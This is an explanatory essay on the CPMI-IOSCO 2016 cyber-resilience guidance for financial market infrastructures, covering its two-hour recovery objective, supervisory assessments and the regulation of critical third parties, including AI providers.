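# The CPMI–IOSCO 2016 cyber-resilience guidance as a model for AI resilience expectations

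## What the 2016 guidance is and what it asks

CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) sets out how payment systems, clearing houses and similar institutions should prepare for, withstand and recover from cyber attacks. Two international bodies wrote it. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) is a forum where central banks cooperate on payment, clearing and settlement systems, with a secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the corresponding forum for securities regulators. Its members regulated more than 95% of the world's securities markets when CPMI-IOSCO (2016) announced the guidance. The two bodies described it as the first internationally agreed guidance on cyber security for the financial industry.

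The guidance is ten years old and does not mention AI, but it is still current. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), which offers voluntary suggestions for carrying out the guidance, calls it "highly relevant and fit for purpose" and leaves its wording unchanged. The toolkit also warns that AI-driven attacks can now find a vulnerability and produce an exploit for it in hours. It advises infrastructures that use AI or face attackers who do, and sets no rules for the companies that build AI.

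### Financial market infrastructures and why their failure spreads

A financial market infrastructure (FMI) is a shared system that financial institutions use to clear, settle or record their transactions with one another. The term covers five kinds of system. Systemically important payment systems move money between banks. Central securities depositories hold shares and bonds, and securities settlement systems transfer them from seller to buyer. A central counterparty places itself between the two sides of a trade and meets the obligations owed to each if the other defaults. Trade repositories keep central records of trades. The guidance generally doesn't cover trading exchanges, though authorities may apply it to infrastructures beyond these five.

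Each of these systems removes some risk from its users and concentrates it in one place. Banque de France (2023) treats this concentration as the downside of the protection that infrastructures offer, and attributes their systemic importance mainly to the number of links they must maintain with banks and each other. Suppose a bank expects a large payment at noon and has promised the same money to someone else by three. If the payment system stops at eleven, the bank is short of cash through no fault of its own, and so is whoever was waiting for its payment.

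The accuracy of a system's records matters as much as its availability. Under the rule of settlement finality, nobody can reverse a payment or securities transfer once it is final. CPMI-IOSCO point out that institutions and their customers rely on this finality for their liquidity. An attack that altered the records could therefore do serious damage even if the system stayed online.

### From the 2012 principles to the 2016 text

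The guidance builds on an older set of standards, CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (PFMI, 2012). (CPSS, the Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems, was the CPMI's earlier name.) The PFMI replaced three separate sets of standards from 2001 and 2004. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *About the Principles* explains that each of the 24 headline principles comes with key considerations, which elaborate its requirements, and explanatory notes. CPSS-IOSCO's *Cover note to final report and two consultative documents* (2012) says most of the principles are broad because FMIs differ in organisation, function and design, and there may be several ways to reach the same result. For some risks, such as credit and liquidity risk, the PFMI set numerical requirements to establish a common minimum. Cyber risk comes under Principle 17, on operational risk, under which FMIs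 were already expected to be able to resume operations within two hours of a disruption.

IOSCO published a staff working paper on cyber-crime in securities markets in July 2013, and the CPMI published a report on cyber resilience in FMIs in November 2014. A joint working group led by Coen Voormeulen of the Netherlands Bank and Hern Shin Ho of the Monetary Authority of Singapore built on this work to write a draft. CPMI-IOSCO (2015) released it for comment on 24 November 2015, with a deadline of 23 February 2016. Benoît Cœuré, then chairman of the CPMI, said the draft paid attention to quick and safe recovery because nobody should count on preventing cyber attacks in all circumstances. The final text appeared on 29 June 2016.

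CPMI-IOSCO state that they do not intend the guidance to add any standard to the PFMI. It supplies detail, mainly on five of the principles: governance (Principle 2), the framework for managing risks (3), settlement finality (8), operational risk (17) and links between FMIs (20). The guidance is principles-based and mostly avoids prescribing particular measures, because a measure that works today may soon stop working as threats change. It also leaves ordinary information-technology controls to existing guidance, though it notes that many successful attacks have resulted from weak controls, even basic ones.

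Neither body can compel an FMI to do anything. The standards take effect through national authorities, which write the PFMI into their own legislation, regulations and policies and supervise FMIs accordingly. BIS describes a three-level monitoring programme, whose first level checks whether jurisdictions have completed that adoption. Since each FMI has to apply the guidance consistently with local law, results can differ between countries, and this worried the industry. Three months after publication, the World Federation of Exchanges (2016), which represents exchanges and central counterparties, welcomed the guidance but asked national authorities to implement global principles without local additions. It also asked for flexibility. These two requests conflict somewhat, because national supervisors will interpret a principle in more ways if it leaves more room for judgement.

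### Why cyber risk needed separate treatment

FMIs already had continuity plans for physical disruptions and technical failures. CPMI-IOSCO give four reasons why cyber attacks strain such plans.

A motivated attacker can keep up a campaign, which makes the intrusion difficult to identify and to remove completely. Even when an FMI knows that someone has broken in, it may not know how far the damage extends.

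Attackers can also reach an FMI through its participants, other FMIs linked to it, its service providers and vendors, the products those vendors sell, or rogue or careless employees. A small participant or a vendor of a non-critical service may be as risky as a major participant or a critical supplier.

Backups can spread the damage from a cyber attack. An FMI may automatically copy its data to a second site, the usual defence against losing a data centre. If an intruder plants malware or corrupts records at the first site, the same process can copy the malware or bad records to the second. Restarting from that copy could then create new risks for the rest of the market.

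The last reason is that malware exploiting an unknown weakness can get past controls and spread rapidly through a network of systems. An FMI therefore needs to be able to detect and contain an attack quickly, as well as keep attackers out.

These reasons would hold for most organisations with valuable systems and many suppliers. What sets FMIs apart is how many others depend on them.

### The eight parts of the framework

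CPMI-IOSCO group their expectations into five risk management categories and three overarching components. The first category, governance, covers who makes decisions about cyber risk and who is accountable for it. Identification means listing an FMI's business functions, the systems and data that support them and the people with access, and ranking them by criticality. An operation is critical if losing it, even for a short time, would materially affect the FMI, its participants, its market or the wider financial system. Protection covers security controls, including building security into systems from the start and segmenting networks so that the FMI has to restore only the affected part after a breach. Detection means continuously monitoring for unusual activity, including misuse of access by staff and trusted suppliers. The fifth category, response and recovery, includes the two-hour recovery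 objective.

The overarching components (testing, situational awareness, and learning and evolving) apply across all five categories. Under learning and evolving, FMIs should learn from incidents and near misses inside and outside their organisation and keep revising their defences.

### Governance

An FMI's board of directors is ultimately responsible for cyber risk. The board endorses a cyber resilience framework of policies, procedures and controls, and sets the risk tolerance, which is the level of cyber risk the FMI intends to assume in pursuing its objectives. Directors should receive regular reports on the FMI's current risk so that they can compare it with the tolerance, and they should consider how changes in products, services, policies or threats affect the comparison. Setting a tolerance means accepting that some risk will remain, and it makes the amount the board's decision instead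 of one that technical staff make by default.

Under the guidance, senior management oversees implementation of the framework, and one senior executive is accountable for carrying it out. This executive should have the necessary expertise and enough authority, independence, resources and access to the board. Those conditions matter most when the executive has to report that a colleague's system is unsafe. The board and senior management should both include members who understand cyber threats and keep their knowledge up to date.

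Qualified people should regularly carry out independent audits and compliance reviews to check whether the framework is adequate and whether the FMI adheres to it. The framework should cover staff and procedures as well as technology, and should state who makes decisions in an emergency.

### Testing

An FMI should test every element of its framework before deployment and regularly afterwards, and report the results to its board. CPMI-IOSCO name four testing methods, which may overlap.

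In a vulnerability assessment, the FMI looks for security weaknesses in its systems and processes, ranks and fixes them, and checks whether the fixes worked. Penetration tests simulate actual attacks. FMIs should run these tests on internet-facing systems regularly and whenever they update or deploy a system. Red teams challenge the FMI's defences from an adversary's point of view in a controlled setting. Their members may be employees or outside experts, as long as they are independent of the function being tested.

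The remaining method, scenario-based testing, tests the plans for response, resumption and recovery. FMIs should include extreme but plausible scenarios, meaning severe events that may have no precedent. The tests should challenge the assumptions behind the plans, for example that the backup will work or that the right manager will answer the phone. Staff should also practise responding to unfamiliar situations.

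Beyond these four methods, CPMI-IOSCO ask for joint exercises with participants, critical service providers and linked FMIs and, where appropriate, participation in industry-wide tests. An FMI that tests alone assumes that everyone else is operating as usual. Testing without that assumption can expose dependencies that its recovery plan overlooked, such as relying on a bank to confirm its own positions when the same attack has hit that bank. Some scenarios should therefore involve breaches in several parts of the ecosystem at once.

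Some FMIs have fallen short of these expectations. CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2022) reviewed 37 FMIs from 29 jurisdictions as they stood in February 2021 and found that adoption of the guidance was reasonably high overall. But three of the shortcomings that CPMI-IOSCO wanted FMIs to address "with the highest priority" concerned testing. Some FMIs did not test their cyber resilience after major system changes, some lacked comprehensive scenario-based tests, and some did not adequately involve the relevant outside parties. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible because the missing tests require the most coordination and cause the most inconvenience.

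### Situational awareness

Situational awareness means knowing the threats an FMI faces well enough to act on them, through threat intelligence and information-sharing. CPMI-IOSCO distinguish threat information from threat intelligence. A report that criminals are using a new kind of malware is information, and it becomes intelligence once analysts have used their knowledge of the FMI's business and systems to work out what it means for the FMI. The purpose is to anticipate an attacker's capabilities, intentions and methods.

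The search should cover threats from participants, other FMIs, and service and utility providers, and may include geopolitical developments that could provoke an attack on any of them. It should also cover plausible events that are unlikely or have never happened. Staff responsible for security at every level should receive the results and use them to set priorities, design tests and direct training.

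Under the guidance, FMIs should decide before an incident what types of information they will share, with whom, and how they will act on information they receive. An FMI that has done this does not have to negotiate confidentiality during an attack. CPMI-IOSCO also expect FMIs to participate actively in information-sharing groups that cross industries and borders and include governments. FMIs should have a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly, with priority for disclosures that help others respond early. The ECB's *Cyber resilience and financial market infrastructures* describes a European example, the Cyber Information and Intelligence Sharing Initiative, through which financial infrastructures exchange information and best practices. The initiative grew out of a board of regulators and market participants.

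### The ecosystem rule

An FMI's ecosystem consists of its participants, linked infrastructures, service providers, vendors and vendor products. CPMI-IOSCO expect each FMI to manage both the cyber risks it bears from these parties and those it poses to them. Managing the risks it poses is more demanding. A company can insure against its own losses and leave its customers to look after theirs, but an FMI also has to consider whether it might pass malware or corrupted data to every bank connected to it.

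FMIs do this mainly through participation requirements and supplier contracts. Participation requirements, the conditions for joining the system, should support the FMI's cyber resilience framework. An outsourced service must have at least the same level of cyber resilience it would need if the FMI provided it itself. A supplier's contract should also give the FMI and the relevant authorities full access to the information they need to assess the supplier's cyber risk.

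Under the guidance, the duty stays with the FMI, and a supplier takes on obligations mostly through the contract terms the FMI can negotiate. This may work well with a small software firm but much less well with a supplier far larger than the FMI. The PFMI contain a separate annex of oversight expectations for critical service providers, and later regimes for critical third parties allow authorities to oversee some suppliers directly.

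### How the European Central Bank made the principles assessable

Supervisors need a way to decide whether an FMI meets broad principles. The World Bank's *Cyber Resilience for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2019) noted that authorities had to assess their FMIs against the guidance but had no detailed method for doing so comparable to the one that accompanied the PFMI. The European Central Bank (ECB) had by then written one. It held a public consultation from April to June 2018, according to ECSDA's *ECB publishes FMI cyber resilience expectations*, and published the final version on 3 December 2018 (ECB 2018).

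The ECB's *Cyber resilience oversight expectations for financial market infrastructures* (2018) keeps the eight parts of the guidance and breaks each into numbered expectations at three levels of maturity. At the "evolving" level an FMI has established and maintains the essential capabilities. At "advancing" it adds more sophisticated tools and uses them across its business lines to manage risk proactively. At "innovating" it also works with outsiders to strengthen the ecosystem, if necessary by developing new controls. Each level includes the requirements of those below it. A few examples show how the wording tightens:

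| Area | Evolving | Advancing | Innovating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Has the collective skill to challenge management on cyber risk | Reviews regular self-assessments of the FMI's cyber maturity | Includes a dedicated cyber expert |
| Testing | Tests recovery plans at least once a year; runs scenario and penetration tests | Adds red-team exercises based on threat intelligence | Has its own red team; tests regularly with peers, participants and third parties |
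| Threat intelligence | Gathers and analyses information from internal and external sources | Keeps a dashboard of likely attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they may exploit | Covers threats arising from participants, suppliers and other FMIs |
| Information-sharing | Defines what it may share, with whom and in which circumstances | Takes an active part in sharing groups | Passes analysed intelligence promptly to the ecosystem |

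The minimum level depends on the type of system. The Eurosystem, made up of the ECB and the euro area's national central banks, expects systemically important payment systems and TARGET2-Securities, its securities settlement platform, to reach and maintain the advancing level. Other retail payment systems must reach at least the evolving level. For central counterparties and securities depositories, the responsible national authorities may choose whether to use the expectations and which level to require.

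An overseer can now compare an FMI's practice with a specific sentence, such as the one about annual tests of recovery plans, and ask about any gap. The ECB nevertheless warns against treating the document as a checklist, because fixed requirements risk creating "a culture of compliance". Under its "meet or explain" rule, an FMI that departs from an expectation must show how it achieves the underlying objective by other means. The overseer judges that explanation in light of the FMI's size, criticality and business model, so the assessment depends a good deal on the overseer's competence.

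The ECB's maturity levels give an FMI a realistic order in which to improve, but they can also delay the collective measures that the guidance emphasises. CPMI-IOSCO ask FMIs in general to organise exercises with participants and service providers as far as practicable. The ECB places regular tests with them at the innovating level, which is above the minimum even for systemically important payment systems.

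The Eurosystem (2024) still assesses FMIs with this method, and the World Bank proposed that authorities outside the European Union use it too. Overseers now combine it with regular surveys and with TIBER-EU, a framework for red-team tests on the live systems that support an institution's critical functions. The Digital Operational Resilience Act also binds securities depositories and central counterparties in the EU, and it requires significant financial entities to undergo threat-led penetration tests. The act does not apply to payment systems under central bank oversight, for which the 2018 expectations remain the Eurosystem's detailed standard.

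## The two-hour recovery objective and how it has worked

### From Principle 17 to the 2016 wording

The two-hour recovery objective predates the cyber guidance by four years. It comes from the sixth key consideration of Principle 17, which CPMI-IOSCO reprint in their 2022 assessment. Under it, an FMI should have a business continuity plan that uses a secondary site and ensures that critical IT systems can resume operations within two hours of a disruptive event. The plan should also enable the FMI to complete settlement by the end of that day, even in extreme circumstances. The FMI should test the plan regularly.

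In 2016 CPMI-IOSCO applied this target to cyber attacks and changed the wording slightly. The two hours now apply to critical operations rather than the critical IT systems of the 2012 text, and resumption should be "safe". The phrase "even in the case of extreme but plausible scenarios" ends a sentence that covers both the two-hour and end-of-day deadlines, while the matching phrase in the 2012 text applies only to the end-of-day deadline. CPMI-IOSCO applied the 2016 phrase to both deadlines when they assessed FMIs in 2022. So although the guidance formally adds no standard, an FMI that can recover in two hours from a power cut but not from a severe attack does not meet the target.

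Under the objective, an FMI should design and test its systems so that it can resume critical operations within two hours, but in a real incident it should judge whether restarting is safe. CPMI-IOSCO ask it to bear in mind that completing settlement by the end of the day is crucial. An FMI therefore seems to have more room to miss the two-hour target for safety reasons than to miss the end-of-day deadline.

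An FMI should also plan for missing the two-hour target. It should rank its critical functions and transactions in advance, which may let it process the most important ones while repairs continue. It should also plan for key people or systems being unavailable for long periods, for example by reverting to manual processing where that is feasible and safe.

The guidance gave FMIs 12 months, until the end of June 2017, to develop concrete plans for improving their capabilities to meet the two-hour objective. CPMI-IOSCO set no deadline for achieving those capabilities, and accepted that recovery from extreme attacks might require FMIs to redesign systems together with their participants and suppliers.

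### Why the clock is fixed

Most companies can decide how long an outage to tolerate by comparing their own losses with the cost of better backups. An FMI's outage mostly hurts other institutions, and the harm depends on when their obligations fall due. Under Principle 8, an FMI should provide final settlement no later than the end of the value date, the day an obligation is due. The damage from an outage may therefore grow slowly for several hours and then jump at that deadline. If a payment system stops at 11 a.m. and reopens at 1 p.m., banks still have the afternoon to make their payments. If it reopens the next morning, some banks have missed their obligations, and their creditors may have missed their own as a result.

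This reasoning supports a short limit that everyone knows in advance, but not two hours in particular over, say, three. Two hours can also be too long, since a system that fails at five and closes at six has only one hour to recover. The separate end-of-day requirement covers that case.

The word "safe" makes the limit tighter than it looks. In an annex to their 2026 toolkit, CPMI-IOSCO reproduce definitions from the US standards agency NIST that separate the time for restoring a system from the "work recovery time", the time for checking the system and its data afterwards. The two are related as follows:

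maximum tolerable downtime ≥ recovery time objective + work recovery time

In the 2016 guidance, CPMI-IOSCO want FMIs to resume critical operations "rapidly, safely and with accurate data", so at least the essential checks have to fit inside the two hours. If restoring a payment system takes the full two hours, no time remains for those checks, even if the market could tolerate a five-hour outage.

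### Recovering accurate data

After an ordinary failure, an FMI switches to its second site. If an attack has corrupted the records at both sites, the FMI has to reconstruct the true ones.

Before resuming operations, a financial market infrastructure needs to know the status of every transaction and every participant's position when the disruption began. The recovery point objective sets how recent the restorable data must be. An objective of one minute means losing at most the last minute of data. CPMI-IOSCO expect this objective to be consistent with the two-hour recovery objective, since gaps in the records take time to fill.

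The guidance suggests that an FMI keep a copy of all the data it receives and processes, including the original intent of participants' instructions. If its ledger is corrupted, the FMI can recompute each balance by starting from an older set of accurate balances and rerunning the instructions logged since then, a process called transaction replay. It can then reconcile the results with its participants' records to check whether they agree. Sometimes a participant will hold the only uncorrupted record of a transaction, so CPMI-IOSCO advise FMIs to consider data-sharing agreements before they need them.

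Replay has to start from a state that the attacker did not touch. The toolkit calls this state the "golden point", a term from CPMI's *Cyber resilience in financial market infrastructures* (2014). To protect it, CPMI-IOSCO suggest storage with no physical connection to the main network, and write-once storage, in which even an administrator cannot alter or delete a record before a set date. However, write-once storage also protects any false balance that the FMI saves there.

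Restoring everything from the golden point is called fixing backward. When the damage is small, an FMI may instead fix forward, correcting live data while it continues from a state it does not fully trust. This can be much quicker, but it only works if the FMI has found all the damage.

Segmented networks can shorten restoration and may allow the FMI to resume some services early. An isolated recovery environment, a set of production-grade machines cut off from the main systems and the internet, can also save time because staff can check and restore backups there while their colleagues are still investigating the attack.

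A non-similar facility is a more expensive option that performs the FMI's core functions with technology different from the primary system's, so a flaw in one operating system or product should not disable both. If the primary system supplied the data, the facility would still process any false records it contained. CPMI-IOSCO therefore describe a design in which participants send their data separately to both facilities. One-way network devices can prevent an intruder from reaching the second facility through the first. The domain name system, which directs participants' computers to the FMI, may also need a separate provider.

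Such a facility may lack some of the primary system's functions. Staff also have to maintain two different systems and test how they interact, and the second system adds its own vulnerabilities. CPMI-IOSCO warn that the added complexity and cost may undermine the resilience the facility is meant to provide. The 2016 text lists a technically different system only as one option to consider.

### Two failures at eleven o'clock

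The payment system from the earlier example stops at eleven while a bank is waiting for money it owes to someone else by three. The system normally closes at six. The times below are invented.

In the first case, a power fault stops the main site at 11:00. By 11:15 staff have confirmed the cause and decided to switch to the second site, which takes over at 11:45 with records complete up to the last few seconds before the fault. Participants check which of their final instructions arrived and resend the missing ones. The system reopens at 12:30, half an hour before the two-hour limit, and the bank pays on time.

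In the second case, an intruder has been changing balances since 09:20:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:20 | The intruder makes the first false entry. Automatic copying sends it to the second site within seconds. |
| 11:00 | A bank reports a wrong balance, and operators halt the system. |
| 11:20 | Staff find the same errors at the second site and rule out a switch. |
| 12:40 | Investigators trace the first false entry to 09:20. The last clean copy dates from 09:00. |
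| 13:00 | The two hours run out. Managers keep the system closed and start processing the most urgent payments by hand. |
| 14:30 | Technicians finish loading the 09:00 copy onto clean machines in an isolated environment. |
| 15:30 | They finish replaying the instructions that arrived between 09:00 and 11:00. |
| 16:45 | They have added the manual payments, reconciled all balances with the banks and closed the intruder's way in. |
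| 17:00 | The system reopens, with closing time moved to 20:00. |
| 20:00 | Settlement for the day is complete. |

The FMI misses the two-hour objective by four hours but completes settlement the same day. If the bank's payment is among the urgent ones, it still arrives by three. Switching sites at 11:20 would have nominally met the objective but put the false balances back into use.

This is a fairly mild version of the attack. The intruder was active for less than two hours, and the FMI had a clean copy made only 20 minutes before the first false entry. If the changes had begun three weeks earlier, technicians might have had to replay three weeks of transactions.

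Replay also has to preserve settlement finality, so a payment that became final at 10:00 should remain final after the restoration. The order of payments matters too, because a bank may need to receive one payment before it can make another. In one of the toolkit's scenarios, an attacker alters the rules that determine settlement order. Rolling back the data then invalidates the day's queue, and participants dispute which order was correct.

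### The case against a fast restart

Critics objected as soon as the final guidance appeared. *Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance*, a 2016 article on the trade news site Risk.net, reported industry sources as saying that some of the guidance's expectations would be difficult and "even dangerous" to meet, and that speedy resumption could be counterproductive. An operator that restarts with the intruder still in its systems may spread false records to every participant. Swift, which runs the messaging network that banks use for payments, says that an attacker may also anticipate the response to an attack and adapt to it in real time. The attacker might, for example, have prepared for a switch to the backup.

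*Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario*, which the US securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, wrote with the consultancy Protiviti in 2023, gives a more detailed argument. Some recovery steps, such as rebuilding a server, take a roughly fixed time after any event. Others, such as finding and removing the intruder, take a variable time that depends on the attack. If the FMI performs the steps in sequence, its recovery time is the sum of the fixed and variable times. Tests can measure how long the fixed steps take, but they cannot establish how long the variable ones will take in a real attack. No test can therefore prove that the FMI will recover in under two hours in every extreme scenario. An institution can only invest in shortening the fixed steps, which leaves more time for the variable ones.

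SIFMA also argues that mandated recovery times distort spending, because an institution may buy recovery technology that brings little practical improvement when better security would have done more to prevent the attack. It cites the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test, after which the Bank acknowledged that attempting to recover by the end of the value date could sometimes harm financial stability more than failing to do so. This casts doubt on the end-of-day deadline that CPMI-IOSCO call crucial, as well as on the two-hour objective. SIFMA's members have an interest in lighter mandates, though as users of FMIs they would also suffer from a botched restart.

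CPMI and IOSCO never presented the target as easy. Finextra's *Vendor relationships in the cross-hairs as regulators zone in on cyber security* quotes Benoît Cœuré as saying that resuming quickly and safely "is not an easy task" and may require innovative thinking. In the final text, CPMI-IOSCO recognise the challenge, point to current and emerging technologies as possible solutions, and maintain that the rationale for the objective "stands irrespective of the challenge to achieve it". On safety, they say FMIs should use judgment in resuming, "so that risks to itself or its ecosystem do not thereby escalate".

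That wording answers the objection that the guidance forces an FMI into a dangerous restart. In practice, how well it protects FMIs depends on whether supervisors accept well-founded delays. Managers who expect criticism for every minute beyond two hours may restart too early, even if the text allows them to wait.

The reply is less effective against SIFMA's point about proof, which seems correct. But that point does not mean FMIs should treat the target as merely an aspiration. An FMI that weighs only its own costs will tend to spend too little on recovery, because others bear most of the losses. A firm target counteracts this even if no test can guarantee that the FMI will meet it. The worry about distorted spending remains, and supervisors would have to assess an FMI's prevention and recovery measures together to address it.

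### What the 2022 assessment found

CPMI-IOSCO's 2022 assessment offers some evidence of how FMIs have coped with the two-hour objective. Thirty-seven FMIs volunteered and answered 85 questions about their position in February 2021. Assessors worked from anonymised answers, asked several rounds of follow-up questions and held a workshop in June 2021. They did not request the FMIs' policy documents, so the results rest largely on self-reporting.

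A significant majority of FMIs reported having plans to meet the two-hour objective after a cyber attack. The assessment's one "serious issue of concern" was that "a small number" had not yet developed such plans, more than three and a half years after the guidance's deadline for concrete improvement plans. All of these FMIs were working on them, but some also had no plan for what to do if they missed their recovery times. CPMI-IOSCO give no exact count for either group.

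The first of four other issues of concern was that "another small number" of FMIs had plans but recognised that these would not achieve two hours under extreme attacks. Workshop participants gave the example of ransomware that compromises data integrity, where an FMI has to trade off accurate data against a timely restart. The other three issues were the gaps in testing described earlier, some of which directly concern recovery. All the FMIs tested the integrity of their backup data at least once a year, but a significant majority did not do so after a significant system change. Most left critical service providers and linked FMIs out of their recovery tests.

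The true shortfall may be larger. The survey did not establish which scenarios each FMI had in mind, and CPMI-IOSCO acknowledge that some may have reported no gap because they had considered milder attacks. An FMI that considered a severe attack and reported that it would miss the target could look worse than one that had never considered such an attack. The sample may also be unrepresentative. CPMI-IOSCO's announcement, *CPMI and IOSCO report on financial market infrastructures' cyber resilience* (2022), also called on the supervisors of the FMIs concerned to act, but the answers were anonymous, so the two bodies could not tell any supervisor which FMIs those were.

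### Planning for more than two hours

CPMI-IOSCO (2026) published the toolkit for consultation on 8 September 2026, partly in response to these findings. Comments were due by 1 December, and a final version is to follow. The draft keeps the two-hour objective but is much more explicit about when an FMI might miss it.

CPMI-IOSCO write in the toolkit that resumption within two hours "would likely be conditional on the integrity of data". They also warn that an FMI that simply resumes within two hours may return to the vulnerable state in which the attack occurred. In saying this, they accept much of what the critics had argued. They suggest that an FMI that cannot be sure of resuming safely consider completing the day's settlement by non-standard procedures and reopening on the next business day. In the invented timeline, managers could have done this at 16:45 if the balances had still not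 matched.

These procedures include settling the most urgent transactions first, processing some of them semi-manually, accepting instructions through backup channels and extending operating hours. An FMI might also temporarily relax a requirement that participants pay money in beforehand. Each creates its own risks. Manual processing makes error and fraud more likely, and a central counterparty may run into problems if it settles certain trades ahead of others. CPMI-IOSCO therefore advise FMIs to agree and test the procedures with participants in advance, and to describe them in their rulebooks, which can give the procedures a legal basis.

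The toolkit gives example scenarios that an FMI might have to plan for. In one, an insider corrupts the software that checks end-of-day settlement and manipulates the logs to hide the changes, leaving the FMI without a reliable audit trail. Regulators demand proof that its data is accurate before it resumes. In another, ransomware encrypts the main systems and the readily accessible backups. Only offline copies survive, and an outage of several days is inevitable. In a third, attackers exploit a flaw in the equipment behind digital signatures, so the FMI could not trust the instructions it receives even if it restored its own records.

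Before restarting, an FMI should have removed the root cause, checked the restored systems and data, and confirmed that the attack has not spread to connected institutions. CPMI-IOSCO suggest that a trusted third party verify that it has not spread. The FMI may have disconnected some participants or suppliers during the attack, and the toolkit sets out stages for reconnecting them. A disconnected institution first establishes what happened, then repairs its systems and provides evidence that they are sound. After that, it reconnects, tests the connection and resumes normal operations. The institution's obligations still fall due while it is disconnected, so the FMI needs another way to tell it what it owes and to receive the money. Otherwise a solvent bank could default on a payment only because the FMI had disconnected it.

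## Who would carry the duty when critical services depend on AI

Suppose a clearing house uses an outside provider's AI model to screen instructions for fraud, and several of its member banks use the same model to prepare those instructions. If the model stops working, regulators could hold the clearing house, each bank or the provider responsible for making sure the work continues. Financial law already places duties on the clearing house and the banks. In the UK and the EU, financial regulators can also supervise a supplier directly, but only after the authorities have designated it as critical.

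### The infrastructure

Wherever national authorities have adopted the 2016 guidance, an FMI is already responsible for the resilience of any AI service it buys for a critical operation. The September 2026 toolkit adds voluntary advice about AI, and CPMI-IOSCO say this advice should not be used to measure an FMI's compliance with any law.

Most of this advice concerns attackers. Security teams used to take days or weeks to detect, analyse and repair a weakness, and CPMI-IOSCO think AI has made that pace too slow. They add that AI lets people who previously lacked the skill carry out sophisticated attacks. An FMI may therefore have to change its risk tolerance as well as its procedures. If its policy allows 14 days to repair a critical flaw, its board has in effect accepted 14 days of exposure. That may have been reasonable when attackers also needed weeks, but the risk is much larger when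 they need only an afternoon.

Faster repairs conflict with the expectation that FMIs test their systems after significant changes. An FMI that installs repairs within hours will have little time to test them, and a faulty repair can stop a payment system just as an intruder can. CPMI-IOSCO suggest "incremental mitigations" based on the methods that threat intelligence has identified. An FMI might block a suspicious address or switch off a vulnerable feature the same day, then test the full repair properly.

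CPMI-IOSCO also suggest that directors receive training on how the FMI uses AI, what attackers can do with AI, and AI provider concentration, meaning dependence on a few AI companies. They do not say how much concentration is too much. Their list of possible metrics for boards includes the concentration of critical service providers, the share of vendors that the FMI has assessed for cyber risk, and how promptly vendors report incidents.

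Counting contracts can understate concentration. An FMI might buy fraud screening, software testing and customer support from three companies that all send their queries to the same model, which would then be a single point of failure. In the toolkit, CPMI-IOSCO recommend mapping dependencies from end to end, including "nth parties", the suppliers of an FMI's suppliers. That would help here, but the FMI has no contract with the AI provider, so it has to rely on what the three companies are willing to disclose.

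Two of the toolkit's example scenarios come close to the failure of an AI provider, although neither describes one. In the first, attackers send staff deepfake videos of senior executives, and a malicious insider is suspected of compromising a subcontractor whose service has no substitute. The resulting data corruption makes a two-hour recovery impossible. The second begins with an attack on a company that processes data for the five largest banks. The payment system itself has not failed, but it cannot do its job because the banks cannot submit payment instructions for four hours before closing time and nobody has prepared a paper-based procedure for urgent payments.

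CPMI-IOSCO published a discussion paper on third-party risk alongside the toolkit. Investment Executive's *Regs aim to guard financial infrastructure* reports that the paper examines six challenges that arise as FMIs buy more of their critical services from outside companies. A few suppliers dominate the market, so an outage at one could spread through the financial system. The paper suggests that the move to cloud computing and AI may strengthen these suppliers' position. CPMI-IOSCO asked the industry how serious the challenges are and how the two bodies could help. The paper creates no duties for FMIs or their suppliers.

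An FMI can find out which models it depends on, keep a manual procedure ready, and pay for an alternative, but it cannot make an AI provider's data centres more reliable.

### Firms that use AI in critical services

Banks, insurers and brokers are in much the same position, and many already depend on outside AI. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports the results of a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. The 53% refers to systems that are important to the firms, so outside AI is used for much more than minor tasks such as drafting emails.

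UK firms are legally responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, even when regulators supervise a supplier directly. In *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin advises firms not to treat such supervision as a substitute for their own checks. From 2027 firms will also have to give regulators more detailed information about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. This should help regulators notice when many firms use the same AI provider, at least where the firms know they are using it.

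In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to have an exit strategy for services that support critical or important functions. These rules cover AI services but do not single them out. For an AI service, a firm needs a second contract and also has to test the replacement model on its own work before relying on it, because another model may answer the same query differently.

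At the international level there are only recommendations. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities and bodies such as IOSCO. On 31 August, it published a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England (FSB, 2026). Bailey regards cyber risk as the most immediate concern about the most advanced AI models. Yong (2026) explains why in the BIS paper *When machines attack*. Such models can find critical vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out multi-step attacks on their own. Yong adds that defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses and respond to incidents faster.

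In the letter, Bailey stresses that financial firms need robust response and recovery capabilities and that critical technology suppliers must be resilient. He asks governments to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models "as a priority". A bank has no say in whether an AI provider releases a model that makes attacks on the bank easier, even if the bank doesn't use it. The FSB is considering what it can do within its own mandate. It also consulted in 2026 on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI, and the toolkit refers FMIs to that consultation.

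Duties on individual firms cannot solve the problem of concentration, however well the firms carry them out. If twenty banks each compare the available models carefully and all choose the same one as the best, they create a common point of failure. Each bank would have a backup plan, but the plans might all involve moving to the second-best model, and its provider might not have enough computing capacity if every bank moved on the same morning. Only an authority that can see the whole market can notice this beforehand.

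### The AI provider

The UK designed its critical third party regime for this kind of concentration, mainly with cloud computing in mind. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier to the financial sector as critical (HM Treasury, 2024). The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, can then make and enforce rules for that supplier, demand information from it and investigate it.

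The legal test depends on the effects of a failure, whatever the technology. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the Treasury may designate a company only if it believes a failure or disruption in the company's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury first consults the company and the regulators, and generally acts on the regulators' recommendation.

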